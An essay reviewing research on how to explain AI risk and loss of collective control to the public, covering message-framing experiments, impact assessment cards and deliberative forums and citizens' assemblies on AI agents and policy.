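Anthis and colleagues found that people mostly place AI on a single scale from tool to humanlike coworker. One interviewee insisted that AI was "still a tool", while another called it an early "proto-entity".

This line makes collective control hard to explain, because it describes the relationship between one user and one system. Someone who pictures the town's housing system as a tool will assume that the housing officer controls it, while someone who pictures a coworker may look for a machine with a will of its own and be reassured to find software that sorts applications. Neither picture prompts people to ask whether the councillors can still change the rule that decides who gets a home. An explanation has to raise that question, for instance by describing a council that votes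 to put families first and then finds that the waiting list hasn't changed.

Messages also lose parts as they spread. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a warning that superintelligence is coming and therefore needs strict regulation. Investors may remember only that it is coming, and rush to fund it. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky, one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. A warning that society might be unable to reverse its choices could similarly become "AI will take over", which many people would associate with *The Terminator*.

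These effects on messages are informed guesses, since the researchers interviewed people but didn't test messages on them. They also think the humanlike image of AI, which decades of films have reinforced, is harder to change than most. That might help explain why wording mattered so little to Hou and colleagues' readers, since many may have had this image in mind whichever version they read. Other images are newer and less settled. For example, some children reportedly say "That's AI" to mean that something is obviously fake.

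### Should campaigners begin with extinction?

Soares and Yudkowsky put the deaths of everyone in the title of their book. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think this is a poor way to build a public movement, even though they take the risk of extinction seriously themselves. They would start with jobs and children, and they offer three psychological reasons:

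- People defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three, which few people would guess, so a story of rapid AI progress feels unrealistic.
- People engage more with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

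Research on other subjects supports each of these, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that any of them operates in communication about AI.

A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

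This method is good at ranking messages but doesn't show how well any of them works. If a message about jobs would persuade 30 percent of people to sign a petition, a message about extinction would rank below it whether it persuaded 28 percent or 3 percent. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could write about a theme. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, and a badly written line could have done the same to the extinction score.

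The researchers wanted to know what would make people act, for example by contacting a politician, but choosing a sentence on a screen is weak evidence that someone would do that. Their focus groups suggest that the winning theme might not lead to action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

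Other experiments count against the idea that most people dismiss talk of extinction. At Harvard, 9 of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Reading about extinction also made Hoes and Gilardi's participants rate AI as more dangerous, though they hadn't chosen to read about it. But these studies ended within minutes of the reading or the talk, so we don't know whether anyone who became more worried went on to act. Trippenbach and colleagues may be right that the message doesn't mobilise people, even if they are wrong about how people react to it.

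Starting with nearer harms has its own risks. A campaign about children and chatbots might win an age limit and then lose momentum. The hope is that it would instead lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers. Environmental politics developed in a similar way, as separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that broadening a campaign like this would take deliberate effort and might fail. People who joined a campaign about jobs and later learned that its leaders mainly feared extinction could also reasonably feel misled.

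### The missing test of jobs against control

People can fear that society will lose control of its direction without expecting everyone to die, but this dispute mostly leaves out that fear. The six themes in the message test did not include gradual loss of control. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people who read about AI as a threat to jobs with people who read about it as a threat to collective control. Hou and colleagues asked about both subjects, but their main texts differed only in wording, not in the danger they described.

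Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write three accounts of the same housing office. In the first, AI replaces the staff. In the second, the staff stay, but the council can no longer change how the AI system ranks families. In the third, both changes happen. A week after reading, participants would answer factual questions, say how worried they were, and decide whether the council should sign a contract that made the system hard to remove. These questions would cover all three results of an explanation, and the delay would show whether any of them lasted.

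The focus groups hint at what such a test might find. One group of politically active, tech-friendly people talked about AI at work as part of a wider loss of control, and participants often spoke of respect and of being replaceable. For people like these, a job may be a natural place to start explaining control, as long as the explanation then moves beyond it.

### Testing whether people can reason about a choice

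One study came close to measuring how well people reason. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 people to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. The participants were AI developers, compliance experts, and members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Some worked from a full impact report and others from a short card that listed the system's purpose, benefits and risks, what its developers had done about each risk, and where to report a problem. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

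Writing an email for or against a system requires people to give reasons, so it tests more than a rating scale does. But good reasons can support a bad decision, and the researchers were testing a card they had designed themselves. Bogucka and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a short description of an AI model was easier to understand than a long one but made people trust the model slightly less. Lower trust would be a drawback for a company, but not necessarily for the public.

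A card like this suits the housing system better than superintelligence, because nobody could fill in the column on what developers had done about each of superintelligence's risks. The housing system's card would benefit from a line on what the council could still undo. Researchers could test other formats in the same way. For example, they might ask visitors to Anthropic's website of economic scenarios to explain why two different sets of answers lead to the same result.

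Learning more about AI may not make people more relaxed about it. In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, as were people who saw it as a high risk. Political ideology and trust in technology firms made no clear difference. The link with knowledge is only a correlation, and people who want regulation may read more about AI as a result. The survey still doesn't support the idea that people want rules for AI because they don't understand it.

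### What happens when people have time to discuss AI

A deliberative forum gives people much longer to think than an experiment does. The best-known version is the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin of Stanford University developed. Organisers survey a sample of the population, give the participants a balanced briefing, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

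In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberation about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, both national samples were representative. Six companies took part, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some also answered participants' questions.

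Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medicine or money. In discussion they became open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess them.

Requiring approval before an AI acts is sensible, but the approval can become a formality, as it did for the housing officer. A future study could test whether participants still choose this safeguard after hearing about a case like that.

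A change to a product would be the clearest sign that a company had listened. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* says the discussions were about real product and policy decisions. When Stanford announced the results, Cohere's chief AI officer said they underlined the importance of what the company already focused on, and a Meta vice-president praised the collaboration, but neither named anything that would change. Companies could make such forums more meaningful by promising in advance to publish which recommendations they accept and why they reject the others.

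An earlier forum with Meta dealt with chatbots. People who didn't use them were much less willing than users to let them be offensive, but the two groups had generally moved closer together by the end (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). This may be because they learned from each other, because they had all read the same briefing, or because disagreeing with a small group is uncomfortable.

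A control group can rule out some explanations for a change of view. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States discussed a Colorado law. The organisers compared them with 273 people who had not taken part. If a news story had changed opinions during the project, it should have affected both groups. Another 52 participants came from Colorado, too few to show anything but large changes, because the margin of error for a group that size is about 14 percentage points.

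The Colorado law covers software that makes predictions and helps decide things such as who gets a job or a home. This makes the forum more relevant to the housing office than most discussions of advanced AI are, but it offers little information about superintelligence.

### Smaller assemblies and bigger dialogues

A citizens' assembly usually involves fewer people than a deliberative poll and asks them to write recommendations together. *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland. Its 40 members, chosen by lot, produced 20 proposals on AI, centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The selection began with 7,000 random addresses from the national statistical office, according to the assembly's report. A random invitation is much fairer than an open one, but people can decline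 it, and those with no interest in AI are probably the most likely to decline.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs discussions on a far larger scale by using AI to moderate and translate them. In one round, *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, people preferred agents that ask permission, even if this makes them slower, and 94 percent of those who used AI daily at work wanted a person to step in when the AI made a mistake. This agrees with what Stanford's participants wanted, which makes both results more believable.

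It is less clear how many people the project has reached. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, while its review of the same year, *Democracy and AI*, reports six dialogues and over 10,000. The two may count different things, such as people and responses, but readers need to know what each figure counts.

Cost is the main reason to let AI moderate public deliberation. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000 in 2020 for 108 members, or nearly £5,000 each. Giving every British adult the same experience at that rate would cost more than £250 billion. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) examines whether automated deliberation could bring some of the benefits to ordinary voters. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that democratic institutions don't yet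 have the capacity to govern such systems. Software that condenses thousands of conversations into ten themes has a good deal of influence over what politicians hear, much like the agenda-setting system that worried Moon and Boudreaux.

Keeping one small assembly going would be cheaper than involving everyone. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly on AI for Britain. Its members could return to a question when the facts had changed, which would suit a subject that changes so quickly. For instance, a briefing written for the November 2025 forum would have missed all of the following year's results in mathematics.

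### Who writes the briefing

Most participants know little about AI when they arrive, so whoever writes the briefing strongly influences what they conclude. Outside reviewers can catch errors and slanted language, but they may miss questions the organisers never thought to ask. A forum on how companies should build AI agents, for example, starts from the assumption that companies will build them. The reviewers may also be close to the project. The Collective Intelligence Project helped check the briefing for Stanford's forum and also advised the forum, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*.

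Superintelligence would be even harder to brief people on, because experts disagree about whether anyone could control it, and a summary halfway between their views might represent none of them. Soares and a sceptic could each write their own case, much as the University of Maryland has opposing experts review the arguments in its surveys. Organisers could also give half the groups one team's briefing and the other half another team's. If the groups reached very different conclusions, politicians should hesitate to treat either as the public's considered view.

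Even an excellent briefing won't make anyone act on what the participants conclude. Ireland's parliament set up a citizens' assembly in 2016 to consider abortion, among other subjects, and the government had to respond to each of its recommendations. The 99 members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides over five weekends and recommended changing the constitution. In a 2018 referendum, 66 percent of voters approved changing it.
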